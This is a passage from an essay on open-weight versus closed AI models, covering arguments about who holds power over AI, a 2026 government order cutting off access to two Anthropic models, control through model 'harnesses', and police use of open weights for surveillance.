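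David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that open releases do little to change who holds power over AI, because a few large companies still control the computing power and data. Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, discussed "open-source AI" again in an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). An October 2024 article in Lawfare similarly warned that open weights are not enough on their own to democratise AI.

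This is compatible with a four-month gap, which shows how good a model the public can download today but not who can afford to train the next one. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, as Transformer expects, people will keep the weights they already have. Those weights will fall further behind with each new closed model unless someone else pays to train an open competitor.

In June 2026, customers of closed models saw how dependent they were when a US government order cut off access to two Anthropic models. The government has since lifted the order. Andrew Ng, formerly of Google Brain, wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the government and Anthropic had both shown their power to control what others do with frontier models. He criticized Anthropic for restricting the use of Fable 5 to build competing models when the company had itself benefited from open research.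 He added that businesses and countries were now hurrying to secure AI that nobody else could switch off.

An order like that would not have stopped a firm running downloaded weights on its own machines. It might have stopped a firm that rented an open model from a hosting company, since governments can give orders to hosts too. The firm could then have looked for another host, perhaps abroad. People who fear catastrophic misuse see the ability to cut off a model as a main advantage of keeping it closed.

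Control may also be shifting from models to the software around them. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* argues that the important decisions now happen in this "harness", which determines what a model can access, remember and do. One developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice line from the same open model. This supports Howard's case for regulating uses, because no one can tell from the model alone which product someone will build. If the large labs control the best harnesses, a customer could have free weights and still depend on a lab to do useful work with them.

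Open weights can also give governments more power over individuals. Devansh told Karen that they would always oppose surveillance, and that the threat of identification might stop people from protesting. Artzi argues that open models are easier to run on people's own devices, which helps protect their privacy. But a police force can download the same weights to identify protesters, and the developer cannot revoke its access.
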